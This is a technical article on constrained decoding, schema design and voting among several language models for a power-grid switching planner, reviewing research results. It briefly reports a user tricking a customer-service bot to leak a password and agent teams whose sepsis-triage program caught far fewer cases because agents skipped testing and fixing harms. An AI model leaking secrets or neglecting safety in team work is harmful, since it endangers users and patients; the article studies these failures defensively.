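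In a planner, masking could replace the right breaker with the wrong one. Suppose the right breaker is B12, which was recently installed and is missing from the schema's list, and the model writes device numbers one digit at a time. It writes "B" and then "1", which the mask allows because B1 is on the list. The model then gives a probability of 0.9 to "2" and 0.1 to the closing quotation mark. The mask blocks the "2", so the quotation mark gets a probability of 1 and the plan opens B1. The schema accepts this command even though it is for the wrong breaker. Without the mask, validation after the fact would have rejected "B12" and exposed the gap in the list.

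### Grammar-aligned decoding

Grammar-aligned decoding tries to enforce the schema while keeping the model's own preferences among valid outputs. Its target is the distribution that would result from discarding invalid whole outputs, with B at 90% in the example. The correction relies on what *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls expected future grammaticality: the probability, c(s), that the model will reach a valid output if it continues freely from the text s. The decoder should choose each token with probability

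p(v | s) · c(sv) / Σ p(u | s) · c(su),

where sv is the text s followed by v, and the sum runs over all tokens u. For A and B the weights are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which gives the required 10% and 90%.

c is hard to compute because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. ASAp, a method from 2024, estimates it by repeated sampling. It starts from plain masking, records after each sample where the model had put probability on invalid text, and lowers its estimates for the openings that led there. It can need thousands of samples before the estimates start to settle. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reaches the exact target by discarding invalid attempts, and it records dead ends to avoid repeating them.

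Özgü and colleagues measured how long this takes with a 7-billion-parameter model and 14 small grammars for logical formulas. Plain masking averaged 3.0 seconds per output and ASAp averaged 16.6 seconds. When limited to 100 samples per grammar, ASAp came closer to the target than plain masking on only 3 of the 14 grammars. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output.

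Their own method, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. The team draws 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and trains a very small model to predict, from the parser's position and the candidate token, whether the output will end up valid. The two main versions took 2.5 and 3.6 seconds per output and, on average, brought the results four to five times closer to the target than masking did. But the correction is only an estimate, and plain masking was still the closest on one of four database queries.

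For a planner that handles a few requests a day, validating outputs and retrying may be more practical. If each retry is a fresh sample from the same request and invalid outputs are discarded, the valid ones follow the target distribution exactly. In the A and B example, this takes two attempts on average. Retrying becomes impractical when valid outputs are rare, and it needs a rule for when to stop.

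None of these corrections makes the model's probabilities more accurate. If the model gives B1 a high probability, grammar-aligned decoding will reproduce that probability more faithfully, even if B1 is the wrong choice. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that the distortion accounts for only a small part of the accuracy that some models lose when they write structured output.

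### Designing a schema for safety

The choice of fields and values determines which mistakes the mask can prevent. When the possible answers are known, a closed list is safer than free text because it prevents the model from inventing a device. The list must be complete and current, as the missing B12 shows. A network with thousands of devices would exceed OpenAI's limit of 1,000 listed values, so its engineers would have to produce a shorter list for each area or job, and someone would have to keep those lists correct.

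Numbers in a schema need units. In one of OpenAI's examples, a weather report has a temperature between −130 and 130 and a separate unit field that accepts only "F" or "C". The receiving program can then convert the value without having to assume its unit. Assuming the wrong unit is the kind of mistake that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter. A model can still write a Fahrenheit reading and label it "C". Putting the unit in the field's name, as in "voltage_kv", means the model doesn't have to choose one, though it may still copy a figure in volts without converting it.

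A schema should also let the model decline. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to fit the schema, and may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema. If a request names a line that does not exist and the schema accepts only plans, the mask prevents the model from saying so. The schema can instead accept either a plan or a statement that no plan is possible, with a reason from a short list such as "unknown device" or "conflicting instructions". The system can then abstain, which means it declines to act and hands over to a fallback or a person.

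The same applies to single fields. OpenAI requires every field to be present, so a model that lacks a voltage reading still has to write something there. If the schema allows the value "null", the model can leave the reading blank, and the program can treat the blank as a reason to stop.

Where the schema places the option to decline also matters, because a model cannot take back what it has written. If the choice between a plan and a refusal comes first, the model must choose before writing any steps. Anthropic's grammar does not apply to the thinking a model does before its answer, so a model that thinks first can work through the task before choosing. But if it finds a reason to decline only while writing the steps, it also needs a way to decline later, such as a final field that marks the plan as unsafe to execute. The program must read that field before it sends the first command.

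## What enforcing a schema does to the content

Constrained decoding guarantees that a planner's output fits the schema, but not that its content is correct. The planner's reliability also depends on how often valid outputs are wrong and whether the mask that enforces the schema makes the model's answers worse.

### How often valid outputs are wrong

Researchers have studied this most closely with tool calls, which resemble the steps of a plan because each names a function and its arguments. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three open models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments. Some requests matched none of the available functions, so the right response was to make no call.

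| Model | Valid calls, without and with the schema | Correct calls, without and with the schema | Made no call when none applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5%, 100% | 52.0%, 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100%, 100% | 55.5%, 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100%, 100% | 54.5%, 54.5% | 46.0% |

With the schema enforced, every call was valid, but more than 40% were wrong. Only Qwen became more accurate, probably because the schema fixed the format of calls that already had the right content. Mistral was about as accurate as Llama when a call was needed, but it made a call in more than half of the cases where none applied. A planner that did the same would write a switching plan for a line that does not exist.

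Enforcing a schema does remove some content errors. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, scored structure and content separately for five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. On a receipt-reading task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Constrained decoding forced them to write 4.98 instead, and their content score on that task rose from 0 to 1. All five models reached 100% validity, but each was tested on only 14 tasks.

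Other errors remained under the mask. One task required two calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without the mask, and the output was valid because the schema required at least one call. A schema requiring two calls would have forced a second one but could not have ensured that it was useful. Another model made both calls under the mask and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

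Dang and Ermon found the same limit with diffusion models. Their method made every tool call valid and raised one model's accuracy on realistic requests from 63.9% to 71.5%, but more than a quarter of that model's valid calls were still wrong. When a user asked only to set an air conditioner to cool mode, the model also set the fan to high and the temperature to 24 degrees. When it calculated sales tax for a purchase in San Francisco, it left out the city and county because the schema made those fields optional. A third call was marked wrong only because it gave a location as "Yosemite National Park, Mariposa, CA" when the benchmark expected "Mariposa, CA". Error rates like this one therefore somewhat overstate the number of harmful mistakes.

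### Errors that a parser cannot catch

A wrong value that fits the schema is harder to notice than broken output. If a bracket is missing, the program stops and can run the model again, but if the plan has B1 instead of B3, the program opens B1 without reporting an error.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how enforcing a schema changes the way models fail. Three models, none with more than 1.7 billion parameters, answered 1,000 short problems, in one condition with a prompt that asked for JSON and in another with an enforced schema.

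| Output | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | Under 0.1% |

Enforcing the schema barely changed the share of outputs that were both valid and correct, and it replaced the invalid outputs with valid but wrong ones. A dashboard that tracked only validity would show a large improvement, but a planner would be worse off because the program rejects an invalid plan and may carry out a valid but wrong one.

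These models are tiny by current standards, and the problems were hard for them. Ray also ran an easier test, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. With the schema enforced, 48.0% of the entries were correct, compared with 91.5% when the prompt only asked for JSON, although all the entries were valid in both conditions. Of the 104 failures under the schema, 102 had only the duration wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute entry. The schema required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1, so a calendar program would have booked three hours without an error.

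### Does the format make models reason worse?

The calendar result suggests that enforcing a schema can make the answer itself worse. Researchers have argued about this since 2024, when Tam and colleagues published *Let Me Speak Freely?*. According to later accounts, the paper found that models were less accurate when they had to reason in a format such as JSON than in ordinary prose.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that some of that evidence came from flawed prompts. In two versions of one task, the instruction to pick one of "four" choices was followed by a list of seven. Some of the worked examples for that task came from a different one. For example, the statement "The Norwegian man was boring" had the answer "race". But in the paper's tests of newer models, reasoning inside JSON was still generally less accurate than reasoning freely, although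 the gap had narrowed.

A format can harm a model's output through the prompt that requests it or the constrained decoding that enforces it. Lee and colleagues separated these effects by comparing free text with output from a prompt that requests a format, with and without constrained decoding. They tested ten models and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing.

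For the six open models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, the request alone lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6 points. The two effects were significant in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the loss already appeared with the request alone.

Asking for a structured answer may reduce accuracy by cutting the model's reasoning short. Structured answers were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of cases, and correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the remedies that work.

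Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, became 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate on average when the prompt requested a format, and enforcing JSON did not reduce their accuracy on average. GPT-5.4 nano did lose accuracy with other formats. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". An older model from the same company scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output covered only JSON. Today's leading models probably lose little accuracy with JSON too, but an engineer using an unusual grammar, such as one for switching plans, should test it.

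### A proof that masking does no harm

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a proof that masking cannot lower the chance of the right answer. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning that the model has already written, and Y* the right answer, which is T tokens long. With Z again standing for the share of probability on permitted tokens, the probability of the right answer under the mask is

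P_C(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T).

Each Z is at most 1, so the result is at least P(Y* | x, R). It is strictly greater if, at any step in generating Y*, the mask removes a token that the model might have written, as with B3 in the earlier breaker example.

The mathematics is sound, but it depends on three premises.

**Fixed reasoning.** The proof assumes the reasoning is already complete, so it does not cover a mask that changes the reasoning. Suppose a planner reasons about the network in prose before writing the plan in 80% of its runs, and is right in 90% of those. In the other 20%, it writes the plan immediately and is right half the time. If the program can find the plan in either kind of output, the planner is right 82% of the time overall. If engineers then enforce a schema with no field for reasoning, the planner has to write the plan immediately in every run,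 and its accuracy falls to 50%.

The same mask looks beneficial if the program accepts only bare JSON. The 80% of unmasked outputs that begin with prose then count as failures, and the planner's accuracy is 10% without the mask and 50% with it. Nguyen and colleagues scored outputs this strictly, counting correct JSON as wrong if the model had wrapped it in code-block markers. Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics rose from 0% to 86.7% under the mask, because almost none of its unmasked outputs met the required format.

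The schema must allow the right answer. If its list of breakers omits the right one, the mask reduces that breaker's probability to zero. Nguyen and colleagues state this condition, and the engineers are responsible for meeting it.

The proof covers tokens drawn at random, but in all but one of the benchmarks the model always took the most likely token. When it does, masking cannot turn a success into a failure under a strict scorer. If the unmasked output is valid, the mask never blocks the top token, so the output stays the same. If the unmasked output is invalid, the scorer has already counted it as wrong. Masking may not help either, because if B1 has the highest score, B3 can become more probable without ever being chosen.

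The proof also compares masking with a single unmasked attempt, not with retries. If B is the right output in the earlier example, retrying does far better than masking.

In the experiments, enforcing the format alone often changed nothing. The larger gains came from schemas that contained facts about the answer. For a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, the schema required exactly four letters. A model that had correctly listed "o, y, a, a" wrote "oya" when the schema wasn't enforced and "oyaa" when it was. The four-letter rule raised one model's accuracy by 17.4 points. A schema with a separate list of breakers for each job would help a planner in the same way.

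### Why some measurements show a large loss

Contrary to Lee and colleagues, Verma concluded that asking a model to follow a schema does little harm to its answers, but enforcing the schema can do a great deal. The test used 200 school mathematics problems and five random seeds.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
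| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Enforcing the schema lowered Llama's score by 25.3 points and Qwen's by only 1.2. Errors in the set-up can produce differences as large as Llama's. In Verma's first run, Qwen scored 27.2% in free text because a setting had left its long reasoning mode on and most answers hit the token limit before finishing.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in scoring. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning, so they looked for the answer even when the JSON was broken. This gives an unmasked model credit for right answers that a program could not have read, so enforcing the schema can lower its score more. Ray scored the same outputs both ways. When right answers in broken JSON counted, enforcing the schema lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. When only usable answers counted, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. In arithmetic, enforcement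 lowered accuracy from 32.2% to 5.3% by the first measure but raised it from 3.3% to 5.3% by the second.

Llama's loss may have a similar cause. If Llama tended to write out its reasoning before the JSON when only asked for the format, the mask would have prevented that, as with the planner that starts with prose.

Scoring cannot explain the calendar test, however. All 200 unmasked entries were valid, so a mask that blocked only invalid tokens would have left them almost unchanged. Something else must have differed between the two runs. The engine's grammar may have been narrower than the schema, for instance by fixing field order or spacing, which a validator ignores. The engine may also have had a fault. Ray found that one model's accuracy under the same schema depended on which of two serving programs ran it, and one of those programs needed a patch before it would work.

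The theorem therefore describes an ideal mask, which the engine a planner runs on may not match. Verma and Ray both recommend comparing output with and without schema enforcement on the model and software that will be used. For a planner, the comparison should count plans that follow the schema but are wrong separately from plans that violate the schema.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

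If the harm comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating them should help. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways with the open models. In the first, the model answered in free text, and a separate request then converted the answer to the required format. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and reduced it in two. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens.

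In the second, the model wrote a hidden chain of thought before its formatted answer. This improved 43 combinations but made 11 worse, mostly on logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues consider the two-step method safer.

In-Writing, the method in *Thinking Before Constraining*, needs only one request. The model reasons without a mask until it produces a chosen trigger token, after which the mask applies to the rest of the output. On school mathematics, Llama 3 8B scored 48.9% when it reasoned inside JSON, 74.7% with a two-step method and 77.9% with In-Writing. The formatted answer added only 5 to 20 tokens.

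Starting the mask at an opening curly bracket, the character that begins JSON, can cut the model's reasoning short, because the model may also write a bracket in the middle of its working. On mathematical tasks, this trigger lowered accuracy by more than 30% compared with waiting for the token that marks the end of the text.

Ray summarises the approach as "reason free, constrain late". In a small test with four models, formatting the answer after the model had reasoned freely produced usable, correct answers 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a schema with room only for the answer. Adding a reasoning field to that schema raised its rate to 36.5%, so a planner that must write everything in JSON should at least have such a field, placed before the steps.

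Formatting the answer in a separate step can introduce errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that a second model sometimes failed to extract the answer in a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, which lowered accuracy sharply. In a switching plan, the planner might write B3 in its prose and the second model might write B1 in the JSON. A program could compare the devices named in each and stop if they differ. That would catch copying mistakes, but not cases where the planner itself wrongly chose B1.

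### When the schema forces the error

A schema can also cause errors that the model would not otherwise make. Nguyen and colleagues prompted four small models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but applied a mask that allowed only alternatives such as "Good", "Impressive", "Bad" and "Disappointing". Each model could still express the right opinion, yet accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

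The damage is worse when the schema cannot express the right answer. CRANE, an earlier method, lets a model reason in prose but applies a grammar to the formulas in its working. The grammar had no function for rounding to the nearest whole number. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this encouraged models to use int() instead, which drops the decimals, so 2.7 becomes 2 rather than 3.

Errors of this kind can affect every model that uses the schema. In the earlier example of the missing breaker B12, three planners from different companies might all identify B12 as the right breaker, but if B1 is the only breaker on the list, the mask makes all three open B1. A system that requires unanimity will then accept the plan, however different the planners' training and reasoning are.

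If the list contains several wrong breakers, the planners may choose different ones, and the disagreement would at least stop the plan. But if one wrong breaker looks closest to the right one, they may all choose it. An option to decline helps only if the planners use it. Another safeguard is to leave one planner unmasked, so that validating its output can expose the missing breaker.

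## How agreement between models is turned into a decision

How much consensus improves safety depends on how many votes a plan needs, which plans count as the same, and what the system does when the planners disagree.

### The voting rules

The simplest method, self-consistency, needs only one model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to reason in steps, sampled 40 outputs for each question and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning. They expected correct lines of reasoning to end in the same answer more often than faulty ones. On school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B reached 74.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 56.5% when it gave a single answer by always choosing the most likely token.

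The most common plan may have little support. If five samples produce four different plans, one plan wins with only two votes. A safety-critical planner should therefore require a minimum share of the votes, such as a majority, and abstain if no plan reaches it.

| Rule | When it accepts a plan | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | It is the most common plan among samples from one model | The leading plan wins anyway |
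| Majority across models | More than half of the models propose it | The system abstains if no plan has a majority |
| Unanimity | Every model proposes it | The system abstains |
| Weighted vote | Its supporters have enough weight between them | The heavier side wins, or the system abstains |
| Lead by k | It is k votes ahead of every other plan | The system draws more samples |

The last rule adds samples only in hard cases. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same idea to office-style workflows, splitting them into small tasks and adding voters when the first votes are split. Because two plans could stay tied for a long time, such a system needs a cap on the number of samples and should abstain when it reaches that cap.

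Weighting the votes is useful when some models are more accurate than others. Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of requests and two others on 20%, their errors are independent, and each request has two possible answers. A simple majority of the three is wrong 5.6% of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. The ideal weight for a model with error rate e is ln((1 − e)/e), which gives the best model 2.94 and the others 1.39 each. The best model then outweighs the other two combined, so their votes never change the result.

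Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) saw this with real models in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. Their best pool of five open models got 83.2% of questions right when all votes counted equally, which was 22 points above the pool's average member but 3.6 points below its strongest.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, weighting each sample by the model's confidence in it, measured as length-adjusted probability, scored 74.1% on the school problems, about the same as a plain vote. The model assigned almost equal probabilities to its right and wrong answers.

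### When two plans count as the same

Self-consistency needs a fixed set of possible answers, or at least some way to tell whether two answers agree. Numbers are easy to compare, but two correct plans can look different. For example, two plans may open B3 and B4 in different orders and have the same effect.

Before counting votes, a program can *normalise* the plans by rewriting equivalent ones in one standard form. It might expand abbreviated device names, fill in default values and sort steps whose order makes no difference. Without this, three correct plans could fail a unanimous vote just because one opens the breakers in a different order.

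Normalising plans too much is dangerous. The early-earthing plan has the same four actions as the correct plan, so a program that ignores order would count the two as the same. Comparing the final state of the network doesn't help, because both plans end with B3 and B4 open and E2 closed. If the program then runs whichever version arrived first, it could short-circuit a live line after a unanimous vote. Two neighbouring steps should be treated as interchangeable only if both orders have the same effect and are safe at every point. Opening B3 and opening B4 pass this test, but opening B4 and closing E2 do not.

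A system can also reach a decision without comparing plans. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026), one model proposes an output and several language-model checkers vote on whether to accept it. If too few approve, the first model writes a new one.

Watts and Sokol tried this on two tasks with six checkers. In the first, a user insisted on a false answer to a mathematics problem, and wrong final answers fell from 62% to 15.6%. In the second, a user tried to trick a customer-service bot into revealing a password, and leaks fell from 22% to 3.2%. Each accepted answer in the first task cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

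More checkers and a suitable threshold can make failures as rare as desired, provided that the checkers approve at least one good output more often than any bad one. This condition may not hold for the hospital plan, because checkers that read the out-of-date diagram have no basis for approving the correct plan more often than the incorrect one.

### Voting on whole plans or on single steps

The longer a plan is, the less often two samples match exactly, so voting needs more samples. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) worked out how many in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. If each step is right with probability p and each sample covers m steps, it takes about 1/p^(m−1) samples to get one useful vote, meaning a vote for the right sequence or for its strongest rival. At p = 0.99, that is 2.7 samples for a sequence of 100 steps and about 23,000 for one of 1,000. Voting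 on whole plans is practical for the four-step switching plan, but very long plans have to be split up.

Splitting has its own danger, because a majority on each action separately can assemble a plan that nobody proposed. Suppose the network also has two transfer switches, T1 and T2. Each can disconnect the hospital from the connection point it shares with L2 and move it to a backup supply. Opening B1 is then safe, as long as one of these switches operates first. Three planners propose three different safe plans:

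| Action | Planner 1 | Planner 2 | Planner 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the hospital to backup with T1 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Move the hospital to backup with T2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Open B1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open B3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Open B4, confirm zero voltage, close E2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each transfer switch gets only one vote, so neither is included in the plan, but B1 gets two votes. The result is the hospital plan, even though all three planners had protected the hospital.

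*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) analyses the same effect in politics. In one example, three voters choose between parties D and R for three offices, and vote DDR, DRD and RDD. D wins every office by two votes to one, so the outcome is DDD, which no voter chose. Brams and colleagues found a real case in the ballots of 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters, who voted on 28 propositions in 1990.

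Voting on the steps in sequence mostly avoids the problem. The planners vote on the first step, receive the state of the network that this step would produce, and then vote on the next. If they choose T1 first, the state they receive before any later vote to open B1 shows that the hospital is on backup. The system should finish voting in simulation before it executes anything, because a disagreement at the third step would otherwise leave the job half done.

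### The Condorcet argument

The mathematical case for voting goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority decisions. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right as the group grows (keeping the number of voters odd), with a probability that approaches 1.

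If three models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of requests. All three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1% and all three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9%, so a unanimity rule abstains on the remaining 27%.

| Voters and rule | Right | Wrong, at most | Abstains, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90% | 10% | 0% |
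| Two, unanimous | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Three, majority | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Three, unanimous | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27% |
| Five, majority | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Five, unanimous | 59.0% | 0.001% | 41% |

The error figures are upper limits because wrong planners may disagree with one another, which can leave no plan with enough votes. The table also assumes that normalising has reduced all correct plans to one plan.

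Requiring unanimity makes sense where a wrong action would do far more harm than a delay. A control room might accept having a person plan one job in four because the models disagree. That would be harder to accept in an emergency, when abstaining can also do harm.

Independence is the assumption that real planners are least likely to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who don't influence each other can still make correlated errors from common causes such as shared evidence. The figures in the table therefore don't apply to planners that all read the out-of-date diagram.

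### An early test with 78 questions

*Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024) tested unanimity on multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 78 questions with answers for India's civil service examination, and human experts judged 57 (73.1%) correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B then answered each question separately. The system accepted a question only if all three chose the same answer.

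When all three models had to agree, the system accepted 45 questions, of which 43 were correct (95.6%). Requiring only two to agree lowered accuracy to 86.9%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 95.6% figure runs from 85.2% to 98.8%, so the error rate among questions accepted by all three could plausibly be from about 1% to 15%.

Requiring unanimity also led the system to reject 33 questions. Naik reports that 19 of these were correct, but if 57 questions were correct at the start and the system accepted 43 of them, it can have rejected only 14. That would be about a quarter of the correct questions, close to the 27% in the worked example.

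Naik used multiple-choice questions because models word longer answers too differently for a program to compare. This format also forced the models to pick an answer even when none of the options was right. The study's results on unanimous answers are encouraging, but planning is harder because there are many more possible plans than options in a multiple-choice question.

### What more samples of one model can fix

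For a given request, a model has some probability of producing each possible plan, and repeated samples are independent draws from those probabilities. Suppose the only possible plans are B3 (right) and B1 (wrong), and the system takes a majority vote. The table shows how often the system picks B3 on two requests.

| Samples | Model picks B3 60% of the time | Model picks B3 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
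| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most common answer. This removes random errors on the first request but makes the mistake on the second more frequent. If half of all requests are of each kind, voting makes the system more consistent, but its accuracy stays at 50% in every row.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this prediction with 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, using five sets of questions and up to 30 samples. On school mathematics, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of problems. But going from 2 to 30 voters raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, because the right answer often appeared but wasn't the most common one. On the other four sets, the gain was 0.8 to 1.3 points.

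These gains are far smaller than the 17.9 points that Wang and colleagues found, probably because of the prompts. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for the answer before the explanation, so most of their models could not reason first, and their samples mostly repeated the same answer. Two models reasoned first anyway, and voting with 30 samples improved them by 7.2 and 2.8 points. A long chain of reasoning has more places for random errors, which voting is good at removing. Raising the temperature did not make up for the missing reasoning, since in the one model they tried it on, the added variety produced more kinds of wrong answer.

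Voting helps least when the model lacks a fact. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, a review of earlier research, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning slips, which vary between samples, from knowledge gaps, which make every sample fail in the same way. They know of no measure that tells the two apart in advance. If a model has no record of the hospital, 40 samples may all give the same faulty plan.

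### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues showed that voting can make models reliable over very long tasks when the conditions are right. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one step in a hundred wrong would be expected to fail after about 100 moves.

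MAKER repeats the following procedure for each move:

1. A small model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the new position.
2. The program discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because confused reasoning tends to produce both.
3. It keeps drawing answers until one is three votes ahead of every other.
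4. The winning position becomes the input for the next move.

If each answer is right with probability p and there is a single wrong alternative, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

In MAKER's voting, only the lead matters, because opposing votes cancel out. If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.9 and an answer must lead by k = 3 votes to win, the decision is correct 99.86% of the time and takes 3.7 votes on average. Requiring three unanimous votes is just as reliable when it produces a decision, but 27% of the time it produces none, whereas MAKER keeps sampling until an answer has the required lead.

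About one answer in a thousand was wrong in the experiment. At that rate, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of a wrong decision to about one in a billion per move, which makes a perfect run of a million moves very likely. MAKER completed all million moves without an error.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Each move had exactly one right answer, short enough for a program to compare character by character, and the description of the disks was always complete and true. The prompt also contained the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately left devising strategies to future work.

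The errors were also close to random. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers printed in the paper for this move, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end. If most samples had contained that mistake, MAKER would have accepted it.

A switching planner, by contrast, has to choose the strategy itself, from a diagram that may be wrong.

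### Letting the models confer

Models can also read one another's answers and revise their own before the final vote. In experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič, two rounds of revision in groups of five raised accuracy on school mathematics from 34.1% to 61.9%. Group size hardly mattered, since accuracy rose by 26.5 points when models revised with one peer and by 26.6 points with 29. Much of the improvement probably came from a second chance to reason, because the models had to answer immediately in the first round. The experiment did not include models that revised alone, which would have shown how much of the gain came from this second chance.

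Discussion can spread useful information between planners. If one planner takes the hospital into account, the others can correct their plans. But discussion can spread a confidently stated mistake just as easily, and it makes the final votes less independent because they all rely on the same arguments. A sensible precaution is to record each planner's vote before and after the discussion. If three planners disagreed at first and then all adopted the plan of one, their agreement is much weaker evidence for that plan than if they had agreed from the start.

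*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussion and review make teams of Claude models safer. The teams divided up a job instead of voting on complete answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about voting. In one task, a manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the teams had to choose what to sacrifice.

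With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams of agents than for programs built by a single agent. The same model's gap was only 3 points on another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. A group chat narrowed the sepsis gap for two models. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

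Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed harm they were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the recommender. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

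Planners that confer could run into the same problem if each relies on the others to check what else B1 supplies. One planner should be explicitly assigned to check the complete plan against a written list of requirements, and that list must include the hospital.

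## What shared errors do to a vote

Condorcet's argument assumes that voters err independently, which real planners are unlikely to do. A designer can measure how much their errors overlap by how often two models make the same mistake, how many independent votes a group is worth, and how often every model in the group fails at once. All three measures require test cases with known correct answers, called *labels*.

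Suppose that each model reviews a proposed switching plan and either approves or rejects it. The arithmetic is simplest with two possible answers, because any two models that are both wrong then agree.

### Two models that approve the same bad plan

Let p_1 be the share of unsafe plans that one model wrongly approves, and p_2 the share that another wrongly approves. Gorbett and colleagues use the term *false agreement* for cases where both accept the same false claim, here the claim that the plan is safe. The rate of false agreement among unsafe plans is

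p_1 · p_2 + r · √(p_1(1 − p_1) · p_2(1 − p_2)),

where r is the correlation between the models' errors. To calculate r, an engineer writes down a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one, and takes the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two columns. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same plans. The formula is the definition of correlation rearranged: p_1 · p_2 is the overlap that chance would produce, and the other term is the excess.

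If two models each wrongly approve 10% of unsafe plans and the correlation r between their errors is 0.4, both approve 1% + 3.6% = 4.6% of unsafe plans, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The second model also approves 46% of the unsafe plans that the first approves, so it catches only 54% of the first model's mistakes rather than 90%.

Correlation matters more as models improve. The overlap due to chance shrinks with the square of the error rate, while the excess shrinks only about as fast as the error rate itself:

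| Error rate of each model | False agreement if independent | False agreement at r = 0.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 25.6% | 1.6 |
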